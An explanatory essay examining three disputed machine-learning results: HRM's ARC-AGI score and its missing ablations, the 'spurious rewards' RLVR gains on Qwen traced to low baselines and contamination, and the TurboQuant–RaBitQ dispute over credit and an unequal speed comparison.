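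The thousand altered copies of each task were more than HRM needed. It came close to its best score with 300 and within 4% of it with only 30. The copies also seemed to help more in training than in voting, since a model trained with many of them scored almost as well when the vote used fewer.

ARC Prize left the identifier embedding for others to test. HRM's developers told the ARC Prize team that replacing it with example pairs would require complex engineering. In earlier versions, the developers had found that example pairs worked well on larger ARC-like datasets, but identifiers did much better on the small official one. The ARC Prize team did not replicate this comparison. It suspected that HRM would not generalise, because the rule the model learns remains implicit in its weights.

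### Confirming a score and confirming its explanation

Testing a model on hidden tasks can confirm its score but not show which part of the system produced it, because all the parts are tested together. HRM's name, its abstract and much of its paper are about the hierarchy, so readers who heard that a brain-inspired model had beaten much larger ones had good reason to credit the hierarchy.

Wang and colleagues described the outer loop and included it in their pseudocode. But they measured its effect only on Sudoku. For ARC-AGI, they reported only that extra passes at test time made little difference. Their one baseline of equal size was an ordinary transformer that made a single prediction and scored 21%. Their own model scored nearly twice that, which they attributed to the hierarchical framework and the halting mechanism together. Because the baseline lacked both, the comparison could not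 separate their effects.

In ARC Prize's tests, HRM scored about 19% when limited to one pass, so without the loop it has no advantage over the 21% transformer. The missing baseline was a transformer inside the same loop. Adding it would probably have needed just one more training run, and ARC Prize's run on the hidden tasks cost less than $150. There is no sign that the 21% baseline was reported too low, which would be a different fault.

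The neuroscience evidence encouraged the same mistake. In a trained HRM, the slow module's activity spread over about three times as many dimensions as the fast module's, and Wang and colleagues compared this with a ratio of 2.25 in the mouse cortex. They acknowledged that the finding was only a correlation. They had also measured it on Sudoku, so it could be real and still have little to do with solving ARC puzzles. Sapient was less careful in a press release on ACN Newswire, in which Wang said that the model "actually thinks and reasons like a person".

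ARC Prize's summary of its analysis also caused some confusion, because one of its main points was that most of HRM's performance came from "memorizing solutions" to the evaluation tasks. The day the analysis appeared, Kellogg (2025), in *Bluesky Thread*, shortened this to say that HRM had mostly just memorised answers. HRM never received the test answers, so it cannot have memorised them. It had learned each task's rule from the examples, as the benchmark asks solvers to do, though in an unusually laborious way. The longer explanation in the analysis makes this clear, but fewer people will read it than the summary.

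Open code made these tests possible. Schürholt's team could change one component of the original program at a time without guessing at the rest, and they published their modified version. They also thanked the HRM developers for answering questions. ASI-ARCH's code was open too, but HRM's claim was easier to check because it concerned a benchmark whose owners had hidden tasks, a testing procedure and an obvious interest in the answer.

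### The Tiny Recursive Model

In October 2025 Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, of Samsung's AI laboratory in Montreal, presented a simpler successor, the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM). She complained that without an ablation table it was hard to tell which parts of HRM helped and why. She also doubted that the fixed-point theorem applied, because HRM makes only four updates before relying on it and the developers' graph showed the states still changing.

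TRM replaces HRM's two four-layer networks with a single two-layer network. Jolicoeur-Martineau interprets the state of HRM's slow module as the current answer and the state of its fast module as working notes. TRM updates the notes several times, then the answer, and repeats. Training backpropagates through a whole round of these updates, so TRM needs no fixed-point theorem.

| Model | Parameters | ARC-AGI-1, public tasks | ARC-AGI-2, public tasks |
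|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer, one prediction | 27 million | 21.0% | 0.0% |
| HRM | 27 million | 40.3% | 5.0% |
| TRM | 7 million | 44.6% | 7.8% |

The research that HRM started did well once others had identified the useful part. In its own replication, ARC Prize obtained 40% and 6.2% for TRM. ARC Prize called 2025 the "Year of the Refinement Loop" and awarded the TRM paper the $50,000 first prize for papers in that year's competition (ARC Prize, 2025). The team with the highest score in the main contest, about 24% on ARC-AGI-2, used components based on TRM alongside a larger model.

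Jolicoeur-Martineau's paper includes the kind of ablations she had found missing from HRM's. On the hard Sudoku puzzles, TRM scored 87.4%. Using two separate networks reduced this to 82.4%, and using HRM's memory-saving shortcut reduced it to 56.5%, close to HRM's own 55.0%. The shortcut may therefore have lowered HRM's Sudoku score far more than its hierarchy raised it. But it's risky to assume the same for ARC-AGI, because the attention-free version of TRM, which did best on Sudoku, scored 29.6% on ARC-AGI-1 and 0% on mazes.

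Two months later, *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues, 2025) examined the trained TRM that ARC Prize had released. When the model was given a wrong or blank identifier, its score fell from 40% to zero. The design explains this result, because the model has no other information about which rule to apply, but the result confirms how completely the method depends on prior training for each task. Researchers were still using this design in September 2026, when *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (2026) described the embedding as the only link between a task's examples and its test puzzle.

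Roye-Azar and colleagues also found that TRM scored 38.25% after its first recursion step and 40.5% after its last. This fits ARC Prize's finding that the loop helps mostly during training. Voting mattered more than expected from the HRM tests. TRM scored 29.25% without voting, when given only the unaltered version of each puzzle.

### Disagreement about Sudoku

In *Hierarchical Reasoning Model: A Critical Supplementary Material*, MIT researchers Ge, Liao and Poggio (2025) compared HRM with a simpler design on Sudoku. They removed the slow module and gave the fast one eight layers. This model performed about as well as the two-module version, which supports ARC Prize's conclusion about the hierarchy with evidence from a second kind of puzzle. They had no ARC-AGI results yet.

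Ge and colleagues disagreed with ARC Prize about the outer loop. The released HRM code always runs the maximum number of passes at test time. When Ge and colleagues let the learned signal stop the loop, accuracy on Sudoku rose from about 55% to over 90%, so they argued that test-time behaviour matters a great deal. Both findings could be true, because Wang and colleagues had found that the number of passes at test time affects Sudoku much more than ARC-AGI.

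Ge and colleagues' explanation, that HRM spoils correct answers if left running, is less secure. Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, found that on the hard test puzzles a correct answer did not change in later passes. If so, stopping early would preserve few correct answers that would otherwise be lost, and the jump to over 90% must have some other cause.

Ren and Liu saw HRM reach the correct answer and then move away from it on very easy puzzles, with only a row or a single cell missing. It kept the solution only about 75% of the time, and sometimes it never found the one missing digit. The fixed-point assumption therefore fails in practice as well as in theory. Adding partly solved puzzles to the training data fixed the problem and raised accuracy on the hard puzzles from 54.5% to 59.9%.

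Ren and Liu also tracked HRM's error from pass to pass on individual hard puzzles. The error typically stays flat for many passes and then drops to zero at once, or HRM settles on a wrong answer and stays there. They call this guessing. Averaged over many puzzles, the error falls smoothly, as it would if HRM gradually refined its answer. Ren and Liu gave HRM more chances to guess by altering the puzzle and by using several saved versions of the model. Combined with the easier training puzzles, this raised accuracy to 96.9%.

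The contrast between guessing and reasoning is weaker than their title suggests. Conventional Sudoku programs also guess and backtrack, and Wang and colleagues used the number of these guesses to measure puzzle difficulty. The results also don't show how HRM solves ARC puzzles. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) tried to trace the model's workings, but for ARC it examined only what information the internal states contained, because the researchers considered the tasks too varied for experiments that alter those states.

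### The developers' later comparisons

Wang and colleagues do not appear to have published a direct reply to ARC Prize's ablations. Fortune (2025) reported in November that Sapient's founders still believed HRM could surpass transformers entirely. Other researchers were moving towards ARC Prize's view. *Universal Reasoning Model* (2025), for example, refers to analyses suggesting that HRM's gains may come largely from recurrence, the repeated use of the same layers, rather than from explicit hierarchy.

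The closest thing to an answer came in May 2026, when *HRM-Text* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adapted HRM to language and included the kind of baselines missing from the first paper, with roughly equal training computation. On DROP, a reading test, an HRM with a billion parameters scored 82.2%, compared with 77.0% for the best ordinary transformer and 79.9% for the better of two models that also reuse their layers. A smaller HRM roughly matched a TRM of the same size while using about half the computation.

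This is the best evidence so far that separate fast and slow modules are useful, though it comes from HRM's inventors. They now describe HRM more modestly than in 2025, as "one effective point" in a wider range of recurrent designs. They did not repeat the comparison on ARC-AGI, so ARC Prize's ablations are still the best guide to what produced the score that made HRM famous.

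## Gains measured from too low a starting point: training with random rewards

The developers of the Hierarchical Reasoning Model left out the most important baseline, but nobody disputed the score of the baseline they did report. In the next case, the baseline's score was the main problem. In May 2025 a team mostly from the University of Washington reported that a language model had gained 21.4 percentage points on a mathematics test after a program rewarded its answers at random during training. Rewarding correct answers had produced a gain of 28.8 points. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) treated this as a puzzle about how such training works. Critics soon argued that much of the gain came from measuring the untrained model badly, and others suspected that the model had already seen the test.

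### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

A base model is a language model that has only learnt to predict text. To make it better at mathematics, developers often use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model writes several answers to a problem with a known solution. A program gives each answer a reward of 1 if the final result matches the solution and 0 if it doesn't, and a training algorithm makes the rewarded answers more likely. DeepSeek used this kind of training to make R1.

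Shao and colleagues used a popular algorithm called GRPO, with 16 answers per problem. GRPO compares each answer with the rest of its group by computing an "advantage":

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

If 4 of the 16 answers are right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so a right answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and a wrong one about −0.6. Training raises the probability of answers with positive advantages and lowers the probability of the others.

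If the program instead ignores the answer and flips a coin to decide the reward, the advantage averages zero whatever the model writes, so the obvious prediction is that the model learns nothing. The prediction is the same for a fairly good model, because although most of its rewarded answers would be right, so would most of its unrewarded ones.

### The claim and its limits

Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model from Alibaba with extra training in mathematics, did not behave as predicted. Its score on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems in algebra, number theory and other subjects, rose from 49.4% to about 71% after 300 steps of training with random rewards. Other defective rewards also raised its score. One run rewarded only answers that matched a wrong solution, and another rewarded any answer that used the box notation requested in the prompt, whether or not the contents were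 right.

The reported figures varied slightly. The June 2025 preprint gives 29.1 points for correct rewards instead of 28.8. Nathan Lambert, one of the co-authors, gave 15.8 for random and 24.6 for correct rewards in his newsletter in May (Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*).

In their first blog post, Shao and colleagues promised "massive math benchmark gains", but they never claimed that random rewards teach mathematics. They stated in their abstract that the same rewards often failed on Meta's Llama models and on OLMo, a model family with open training data. Their paper was also a critique of other people's preprints. They tested two recently published methods that needed little or no correct feedback, and found that these too worked on Qwen models and mostly failed elsewhere. They advised researchers to stop drawing conclusions about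 RLVR from Qwen alone.

Their explanation was that training had brought out something the model could already do. The main candidate was "code reasoning", in which Qwen writes a short Python program as part of its answer and predicts the program's output without running it. Before this training, the model did this in 65% of its answers. It was right 60.9% of the time when it used code and 28.0% when it didn't. After training with random rewards, the share of answers with code reached 95.6%.

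How much of the gain could that explain? If the accuracy of each style had stayed the same, the overall score would have become

0.956 × 60.9 + 0.044 × 28.0 ≈ 59.5%

That is a gain of about 10 points, a little under half of the 21.4. The estimate is rough, partly because the model may have been using code on the easier questions. But it suggests that something besides code was improving. Shao and colleagues described code reasoning as a case study rather than a full explanation.

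### Seven popular papers with low baselines

Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven papers on reinforcement learning for language models, each with 50,000 to more than 500,000 views on X. One was *Spurious Rewards*, another was about training a model on a single example, and three were about rewarding a model for its own confidence. Without rerunning any training, they compared each paper's score for the model before reinforcement learning with scores for the same model in Qwen's official releases or in standardised evaluations.

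Most of the papers reported much lower baselines than these other sources did. In quite a few cases, the trained model scored lower than the untrained model had in someone else's test. The critics concluded that most of the papers left it unclear how much reinforcement learning had improved the models, since fixing the test settings could produce the same scores without any training. Measuring a baseline under poor settings exaggerates the gains from a new method, much as running a rival method on weaker hardware does.

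For *Spurious Rewards*, the critics replaced the 49.4% with 64.3%, a score from *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025). Prabhu co-wrote that paper, so the critics were partly relying on their own measurements. But the score doesn't seem to be an outlier, because at least two other groups had measured about 64% for the same model.

### How test settings lower a score

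Fifteen points is a lot for a model to gain without any training. Several settings can contribute.

The prompt is probably the most important factor in the low starting scores. Chat models are trained with a template, a fixed set of markers around the user's question and the reply. A base model has not been trained on such conversations, so the template can make its answers worse. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, tested Qwen's base models with and without the official template and found that the template lowered their scores substantially.

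A program has to find the final answer in the model's text, a step called parsing. If the program checks only for a boxed answer and the model writes "so x = 7" instead, a correct solution scores zero. Training can teach a model to box its answers, which raises the score without improving the mathematics. Showing the model a few worked examples in the prompt has a similar effect without any training.

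Sampling settings also affect scores. A language model chooses each token partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that changing the temperature moved accuracy by up to 15 points. A limit on answer length can cut a model off before it finishes, so the untrained model needs the same limit as the trained one.

Shao and colleagues' own appendix shows how sensitive this particular model was. They gave the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B five different prompts:

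| Prompt | Accuracy on MATH-500 | Answers that the program could parse |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen's default | 49.4% | 78.9% |
| The words "Math Problem" before the question | 55.8% | 72.1% |
| From the SimpleRL-Zoo project | 63.2% | 85.4% |
| From *A Sober Look* | 61.6% | 93.1% |
| "Lorem ipsum" placeholder text | 68.8% | 84.1% |

The best prompt was a paragraph of meaningless Latin. Parsing cannot fully explain its higher score, because the prompt with the most readable answers did not have the highest accuracy. Assuming every unreadable answer was marked wrong, Qwen got 63% of its readable answers right with the default prompt and 82% with the Latin. So the prompt affected how well the model solved problems as well as how it presented the results. In a separate experiment, forcing each answer to begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised the default score from 49.4% to 64.4%.

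Hochlehnert and colleagues found similar problems across the field. The 2024 AIME, a competition exam, has only 30 questions, so one extra correct answer adds 3.3 points, and results varied widely with the random seed. Even changing the computer cluster moved one model's score by up to 8 points. The researchers found no statistically significant improvement in Open-RS, a set of small models whose developers had reported gains of 10 to 15 points. On MATH-500, however, their score for Qwen2.5-Math-7B varied by only about half a point between runs, so chance does not explain the difference between 49.4% and 64.3%.

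### What is left of the gain

With random rewards, the model went from 49.4% to 70.8%. If its true starting point was 64.3%, the gain shrinks from 21.4 points to 6.5. The same subtraction for the other rewards in the June preprint gives:

| Reward | Final score | Gain from 49.4% | Gain from 64.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 78.5% | 29.1 | 14.2 |
| The model's own majority answer | 76.5% | 27.1 | 12.2 |
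| Correct answer to a single example | 75.4% | 26.0 | 11.1 |
| Wrong answers only | 73.5% | 24.1 | 9.2 |
| Random | 70.8% | 21.4 | 6.5 |
| Box notation only | 63.2% | 13.8 | −1.1 |

Correct rewards beat random ones by 7.7 points with either baseline. But random rewards produce 74% of the gain from correct rewards in the third column and only 46% in the fourth, so the claim that they "nearly match" correct rewards depends on the low baseline.

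All of this assumes that better test settings would not change the trained model's score. If they raised the scores before and after training by 15 points each, the trained model would reach about 86% and the gain would still be 21.4 points.

A LessWrong reader pointed this out soon after the critics posted their analysis there. The reader said the critics should have tested both the base model and the trained models under the same improved settings. The reader also found 49% believable, because Qwen's paper reported only 55.4% for the base model on MATH. The critics answered that 55.4% was for the full MATH benchmark, not MATH-500. But if the 500 problems are about as hard as the full set, chance would typically produce a difference of about 2 points, not 9, so test settings probably account for some of that gap too.

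The critics agreed on the main point. They said that ideally someone would re-evaluate all the models in one setup, but that as far as they knew, the papers' authors had not released the trained weights. They added that if better settings alone can raise accuracy, it's doubtful that training improved reasoning. The reader, who had first taken the post as a takedown, now concluded only that the papers gave too little evidence for confidence in their findings. That seems right, because a low baseline makes a gain uncertain, but showing that the gain is false requires another measurement.

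There is some evidence on the missing measurement, and it mostly favours the critics. Hochlehnert and colleagues took three versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B that other groups had trained with reinforcement learning, and tested them under the settings that gave the base model 64.3%. The three scored 76.5% to 79.4%, close to the 78.5% that Shao and colleagues reported for training with correct rewards under their own settings. Better settings therefore seem to help the base model much more than trained ones, though the two groups tested models from different training runs. Ordinary reinforcement learning still added 12 to 15 points to the properly measured baseline.

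### The authors' follow-up

Shao and colleagues do not appear to have answered the critique directly. The closest they came to a reply is *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a blog post that accompanied the June preprint. In it they present the placeholder-text result, ask whether it is "a feature or a bug", and say that their main findings hold across several prompts. They also link to trained models, which removed the obstacle the critics had mentioned.

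The preprint's appendix has the experiment behind that statement. The team repeated the training with each prompt and found that runs with three of them, which started at 49.4%, 55.8% and 63.2%, ended at similar scores. The choice among these three prompts therefore has little effect on the final score, but it changes the measured gain by up to about 14 points. The experiment still doesn't test one trained model under several settings.

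### Contamination

Random rewards contain no information about the test, so whatever raised the score must already have been in the model. Wu and colleagues suspected that the model had seen the test problems during training. They first gave models the opening 60% of each MATH-500 problem and asked them to continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases and gave the correct answer to 53.6% of these incomplete problems. The figures for Llama3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%.

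A model can complete some problems simply because their endings are predictable, which is why the comparison with Llama matters. Wu and colleagues also tried a newer test, the May 2025 edition of LiveMathBench, on which Qwen's completion rate was 0.0%. This contrast is hard to explain unless MATH-500 problems were in Qwen's training data. However, the completion test can miss problems that appeared in the training data in paraphrased form, and a model that has memorised a question has not necessarily memorised its answer.

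Results in the *Spurious Rewards* preprint suggest the same thing. Training with random rewards added 10.2 points on the 2024 AIME, but the gains from defective rewards largely vanished on the 2025 exam, which was released after the models. In Wu and colleagues' completion test, Qwen reproduced 20% of the 2024 problems and none from 2025. The 2025 exam is also harder for these models, so leaked questions may not fully explain the difference in gains.

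For a cleaner experiment, Wu and colleagues wrote a program that generates arithmetic problems from random numbers, so that no model can have seen them. The answers are often long decimals, which a model would almost never match exactly, so they used a reward that gives partial credit:

reward = 1 − 0.5 × min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 × min(|a − b| / (|b| + ε), 1)

Here a is the model's answer, b is the correct answer, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. An answer of 100.5 to a problem whose solution is 100 earns a reward of about 0.75. The researchers trained Qwen on 700 problems and kept 300 for testing. Qwen improved steadily with correct rewards. Training was unstable and brought no reliable gain with random rewards, and performance collapsed with inverted rewards.

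Wu and colleagues concluded that contamination was the main cause of the original effect. The completion test is strong evidence that the questions leaked, but the arithmetic experiment is weaker evidence about the cause, because long sums differ from MATH-500 in other ways. Code reasoning or a better answer format might help less with long sums, for example. Shao and colleagues had also found that Qwen stayed accurate on familiar problems when they changed the numbers, which a model reciting stored answers could not do. Lambert suspected that Qwen's training data had included the test questions with different numbers. This milder form of contamination would fit both findings.

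### Bias in the training algorithm

Shao and colleagues pointed to clipping, a part of GRPO that stops the model from changing too much at once, to explain how random rewards can push a model in a consistent direction, which test settings and leaked questions can't explain. The algorithm tracks the ratio of each token's new probability to its old one. Once the ratio rises above 1.2, further rewards have no effect but penalties still do, so random feedback lowers the token's probability on average. Below 0.8, penalties have no effect but rewards still do, so random feedback raises it on average.

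A token with a probability of 0.02 reaches the upper limit at 0.024. For a token with a probability of 0.85, the limit would be 1.02, which no probability can reach, so the downward push never applies to that token. Over many updates, the model should produce more of the output it already produces often. This helps Qwen, which often writes code and tends to answer correctly when it does, but it doesn't help a model without that pattern.

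When the team turned clipping off, the average gain disappeared, though some runs still reached high scores by chance. The team left the exact mechanism to future work.

Oertell, Zhan and colleagues tested the idea with other algorithms. With two methods that follow the reward without such shortcuts, performance stayed flat under random rewards, as theory predicts. GRPO improved the model with one random seed and made it worse with another. They also tested GRPO on a problem without language or mathematics, a choice between two options with equal average rewards, and it drifted towards whichever option it had favoured at the start. This supports the idea of a bias towards existing behaviour, but the run that got worse suggests that the benefit is less dependable than it looks from a single training curve.

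Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, disagree with part of this account. They derived a bound on the direct effect of clipping and argue that the effect is too small to serve as a learning signal. In their view, clipping makes the model's output less varied, which only sometimes helps. They also report similar gains from random rewards on Llama and QwQ, and conclude that contamination of Qwen-Math cannot be the full explanation. The Llama result is the stronger evidence, because QwQ also comes from the Qwen team. It conflicts with Shao and colleagues' findings, possibly because Chen and colleagues included distilled models, which are trained on another model's answers.

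### How the explanations fit together

These explanations conflict less than their authors sometimes suggest, because they answer different questions. Test settings concern how large the gain really was, the bias in GRPO concerns how random rewards could change the model at all, and contamination concerns what the model already contained that training could bring out. A model could learn the expected format, write more code and recall more leaked problems in the same training run.

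*Mirage or Method?*, a study by a different group (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), supports this reading. The researchers measured how good a model already was at a task by pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is right. For example, if a model solves a problem 10% of the time, its pass@16 is 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or about 81%. Many of the surprising results, including those from inaccurate rewards and single examples, appeared only when the model was already strong at the task, while standard training with correct rewards also worked on harder tasks. A high pass@k can come from real skill or from leaked questions, so this finding does not show how much contamination contributed.

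*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) traces the recall of memorised solutions to layers 18 to 20 of the model, with later layers adapting to the result, and reports that adjusting parts of this circuit can strengthen or suppress the effect. But its tests count a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, which assumes part of what must be proved to support a contamination theory.

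### What researchers now accept

Wu and colleagues reproduced the score increase on MATH-500 with the original setup, then showed that Qwen's apparent gains mostly brought it up to the level the untrained model reached without the chat template. Few people now argue that the increase reflects better reasoning. Shao and colleagues revised their abstract in February 2026 to say that such gains "do not reflect genuine capability improvements", and the paper appeared at ICML that year. The revised abstract attributes the gains to clipping bias and still reports the 21.4-point increase.

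Researchers also broadly agree that correct rewards do something random ones cannot, and that a result obtained only with Qwen on an old mathematics test needs checking on other models and newer problems. In its summary for ICML, the *Spurious Rewards* team recommends that future studies include control runs with defective rewards, such as random ones. Researchers still disagree about how much of the gain comes from contamination and whether Llama benefits from random rewards at all.

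## Disputed credit and an unequal speed test: TurboQuant

The dispute over TurboQuant was about hardware and credit. *TurboQuant* (Zandieh, Daliri and colleagues, 2025) presented a way to compress the lists of numbers that language models and search engines store. In one of the paper's tables, TurboQuant takes 0.0013 seconds to do a job that takes an earlier method, RaBitQ, about 38 minutes. RaBitQ's first author later objected that the TurboQuant researchers had run his method on one core of an ordinary processor and their own on a powerful graphics processor. He also accused them of misdescribing RaBitQ. Readers can check much of this in the published papers, but his account is the main source for the part about private emails.

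### Compressing a model's working memory

When a language model reads a token, each of its attention layers computes two kinds of vector (list of numbers), keys and values, and stores them in the key-value cache. To produce the next token, the model compares a new vector with every stored key by taking an inner product, which means multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the results. The larger the inner product, the more weight the model gives that earlier token.

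The cache grows with the text. Llama 3.1 8B, which Zandieh and colleagues used in most of their language tests, has 32 layers, and each stores 8 keys and 8 values of 128 numbers for every token. At 2 bytes (16 bits) per number, that comes to

32 × 16 × 128 × 2 = 131,072 bytes per token

A text of 100,000 tokens therefore needs about 13 gigabytes, nearly as much as the model itself. At 3.5 bits per number, it would need less than 3 gigabytes.

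Vector quantisation replaces each vector with a short code that software can decode into an approximation of the original. The simplest method rounds every number to one of a few permitted levels. This works badly when a few numbers are much larger than the rest, because levels spread widely enough to cover the large ones are too coarse for the others. Some methods store separate settings for each small block of numbers, which uses up some of the memory saved. Others learn a code from sample data, which is too slow for a cache that fills up while the model is running. Search engines that compare documents by their vectors have a similar problem, though they usually have more time to prepare.

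### Rotation, a known distribution and rounding

TurboQuant first scales each vector to length 1 and stores the original length separately. It then multiplies every vector by the same random rotation matrix. Rotation preserves lengths and angles but spreads any large number over all the coordinates. For example, a vector with a single 1 and 127 zeros becomes one whose entries are typically around 1/√128, or 0.09, in magnitude.

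Whatever the original vector was, each coordinate now follows a known probability distribution. For d coordinates, its density is

f(x) = Γ(d/2) / (√π Γ((d − 1)/2)) × (1 − x²)^((d − 3)/2)

where Γ extends the factorial to fractions. This is a shifted Beta distribution. For large d it is close to a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√d.

Since the distribution is known in advance, the standard Lloyd–Max procedure can find the best rounding levels just once. With 2 bits per coordinate there are four levels, at ±0.453/√d and ±1.51/√d. For d = 128 these are ±0.040 and ±0.133, so a coordinate of 0.11 gets the code for 0.133. To decode, the program looks up the levels and reverses the rotation. Rounding each coordinate separately loses little because the coordinates are almost independent in high dimensions.

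TurboQuant's expected squared error for a vector of length 1 is about 0.36 with 1 bit per coordinate, 0.117 with 2, 0.03 with 3 and 0.009 with 4. Zandieh and colleagues prove an upper bound of (√3π/2) × 4⁻ᵇ for b bits, and show that no method can guarantee less than 4⁻ᵇ on every input. TurboQuant's error is therefore at most about 2.7 times the lowest that any method can guarantee.

Rounding also tends to shrink inner products. With 1 bit, the estimates average 2/π, or 64%, of the true value. The paper therefore includes a second, unbiased version of the method, which uses b − 1 bits for rounding and the last bit for the remaining error. It multiplies this error by another random matrix and stores only the signs of the results, a technique called QJL. The estimates are then right on average, but individual ones vary more.

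### From preprint to share prices

The paper appeared on arXiv in April 2025. On LongBench, a set of tasks with long documents, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 50.06 with its full 16-bit cache, the same with TurboQuant at 3.5 bits, and 49.44 with TurboQuant at 2.5 bits. In searches among 100,000 vectors, Zandieh and colleagues found the true best match more often with TurboQuant than with RaBitQ or product quantisation, an older method that learns its code from the data. They also reported in their abstract that TurboQuant cut the time needed to index the vectors, or prepare them for searching, to "virtually zero".

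ICLR accepted the paper in January 2026. On 24 March, Zandieh and Mirrokni (2026) claimed in *TurboQuant*, a post on Google's research blog, that the method could cut cache memory at least sixfold, compress the cache to 3 bits without any loss of accuracy, and run one step of attention up to eight times faster. The paper had claimed unchanged quality only at 3.5 bits. The eightfold speed-up was relative to 32-bit keys, but the paper's uncompressed cache uses 16 bits. Samsung Electronics shares fell 4.8% and SK Hynix shares 5.9%, according to a 25 March news report cited by Ben-Basat, Ben-Itzhak and colleagues (2026) in *A Note on TurboQuant and the Earlier DRIVE/EDEN Line of Work*.

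### Gao's complaints and the reply

The same month, Jianyang Gao, a researcher at ETH Zurich and the first author of the RaBitQ papers, went public. Gao, in *TurboQuant and RaBitQ*, made three complaints:

- The TurboQuant paper leaves random rotation out of its description of RaBitQ, although both methods start with it.
- It calls RaBitQ's theoretical guarantees "suboptimal" without any argument.
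- It compares RaBitQ on a single processor core with TurboQuant on an Nvidia A100 GPU.

Gao also described private emails about the dispute. By Gao's account, the second author of the TurboQuant paper, Majid Daliri, asked for help in January 2025 with debugging his own Python translation of RaBitQ's code. In May, after the preprint came out, the RaBitQ team explained why their guarantees were optimal. Daliri said he had told his co-authors, but stopped replying when the team asked for corrections. In November the team found the uncorrected paper among the ICLR submissions and wrote to the programme chairs, who did not answer. The team emailed all the authors in March 2026. Amir Zandieh promised to correct the passages on theory and speed after the conference, but declined to discuss the similarity between the methods.

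Daliri then replied on OpenReview. According to Machine Heart's *TurboQuant's Alleged Misconduct*, he said that rotation was a standard technique older than RaBitQ, and that TurboQuant's novelty lay in working out the exact distribution of the rotated coordinates and the best quantiser for it. He said the authors would correct the remark about optimality. He also argued that speed was not central to the paper, which would keep its value without the RaBitQ timings, and that the critics had raised these issues only after TurboQuant became widely known.

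### The missing rotation

Gao is right about the text. In their April 2025 version, Zandieh and colleagues present RaBitQ as a "grid-based" form of product quantisation that projects a uniform grid onto a sphere and searches for the nearest point. They don't mention the rotation. *RaanA*, a paper from the same month by other researchers on compressing model weights, does mention it, describing RaBitQ as rotating a vector and then turning it into small whole numbers with a rescaling factor.

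RaBitQ and TurboQuant are different methods, but they are more closely related than a reader of the TurboQuant paper would guess. With 1 bit, both store just the sign of each rotated coordinate. With 2 bits, RaBitQ's levels are −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5 times the rescaling factor, so the outer levels are 3 times as far from zero as the inner ones. In TurboQuant they are 3.3 times as far. The differences grow with more bits, because RaBitQ's levels are evenly spaced and TurboQuant's are closer together near zero. RaBitQ also fits its rescaling factor to each vector.

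Daliri is right that rotation is older than RaBitQ. That would be a good reason not to credit Gao with inventing it, but it doesn't explain why the paper left the main step out of its description of his method. RaBitQ was also one of only two rival methods in the search experiments, which sets it apart from the many other papers that use rotation.

A bigger problem for the claim of novelty is that both things Daliri named as new had appeared in earlier papers. DRIVE (2021) and EDEN (2022) are methods for compressing the updates that many devices send to a central server when they train a model together. Their developers, Ben-Basat and colleagues, point out that the DRIVE paper had already derived the shifted Beta distribution. The EDEN paper used the Lloyd–Max procedure and printed 2-bit levels of ±0.45278 and ±1.51042, the same as TurboQuant's after rounding. The April 2025 preprint's survey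 of related work mentions neither method.

This history also casts doubt on part of Gao's claim that RaBitQ was the first work to combine random rotation with vector quantisation and establish optimal guarantees. The part about optimal guarantees may well be correct, but the combination is older, and Ben-Basat and colleagues say they have told the RaBitQ team this.

According to Gao, at least one formal reviewer pointed out that RaBitQ and TurboQuant both used random projection, and asked for a fuller discussion. TurboQuant's authors then moved their description of RaBitQ from the main text to an appendix. Machine Heart reports that a reviewer who had scored the paper highly later complained that the final version still did not discuss the differences in design. Reviewers therefore caught the problem, but the conference published the paper without a proper fix.

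Omitted or slanted citations are among the easier warning signs to check for. A reader only has to open the cited paper and compare its method section with the new paper's summary of it, which might take an hour. An omission is especially suspicious if the new paper presents the missing part as its own key step. Knowing the wider field still helps, because a reader who checked only RaBitQ would have missed EDEN.

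### The word "suboptimal"

The RaBitQ guarantee concerns how many bits per coordinate, b, are needed to keep the error in an inner product below ε with probability at least 1 − δ. As *Block-Sphere Vector Quantization* (2026) restates it, the answer is

b = Θ(log((1/(dε²)) × log(1/δ)))

where Θ means "up to a constant factor". Gao says that this matches the optimal bound in a 2017 paper by Noga Alon and Bo'az Klartag.

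Zandieh and colleagues attributed the supposed weakness to "loose analysis" but gave no derivation. Daliri's later explanation has some merit, because a constant factor in the number of bits appears in the exponent of the error. With the best possible constant, two extra bits divide the squared error by 16, but with a constant twice as large they divide it only by 4. The main theorem does not specify the constant, but the proof in the RaBitQ appendix gives a strict bound, as Daliri conceded. The criticism was therefore wrong, although the theorem's wording made the mistake easier to make.

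If the RaBitQ team explained this in May 2025, the TurboQuant team had about four months to change one sentence before submitting to ICLR. Calling one guarantee optimal and the other suboptimal is also an incomplete comparison, because RaBitQ's guarantee limits the chance of a large error, while TurboQuant's limits the average squared error.

### A million-fold difference in speed

Zandieh and colleagues reported these times, in seconds, for compressing vectors of three sizes to 4 bits per coordinate:

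| Method | 200 coordinates | 1,536 coordinates | 3,072 coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product quantisation | 37.04 | 239.75 | 494.42 |
| RaBitQ | 597.25 | 2,267.59 | 3,957.19 |
| TurboQuant | 0.0007 | 0.0013 | 0.0021 |

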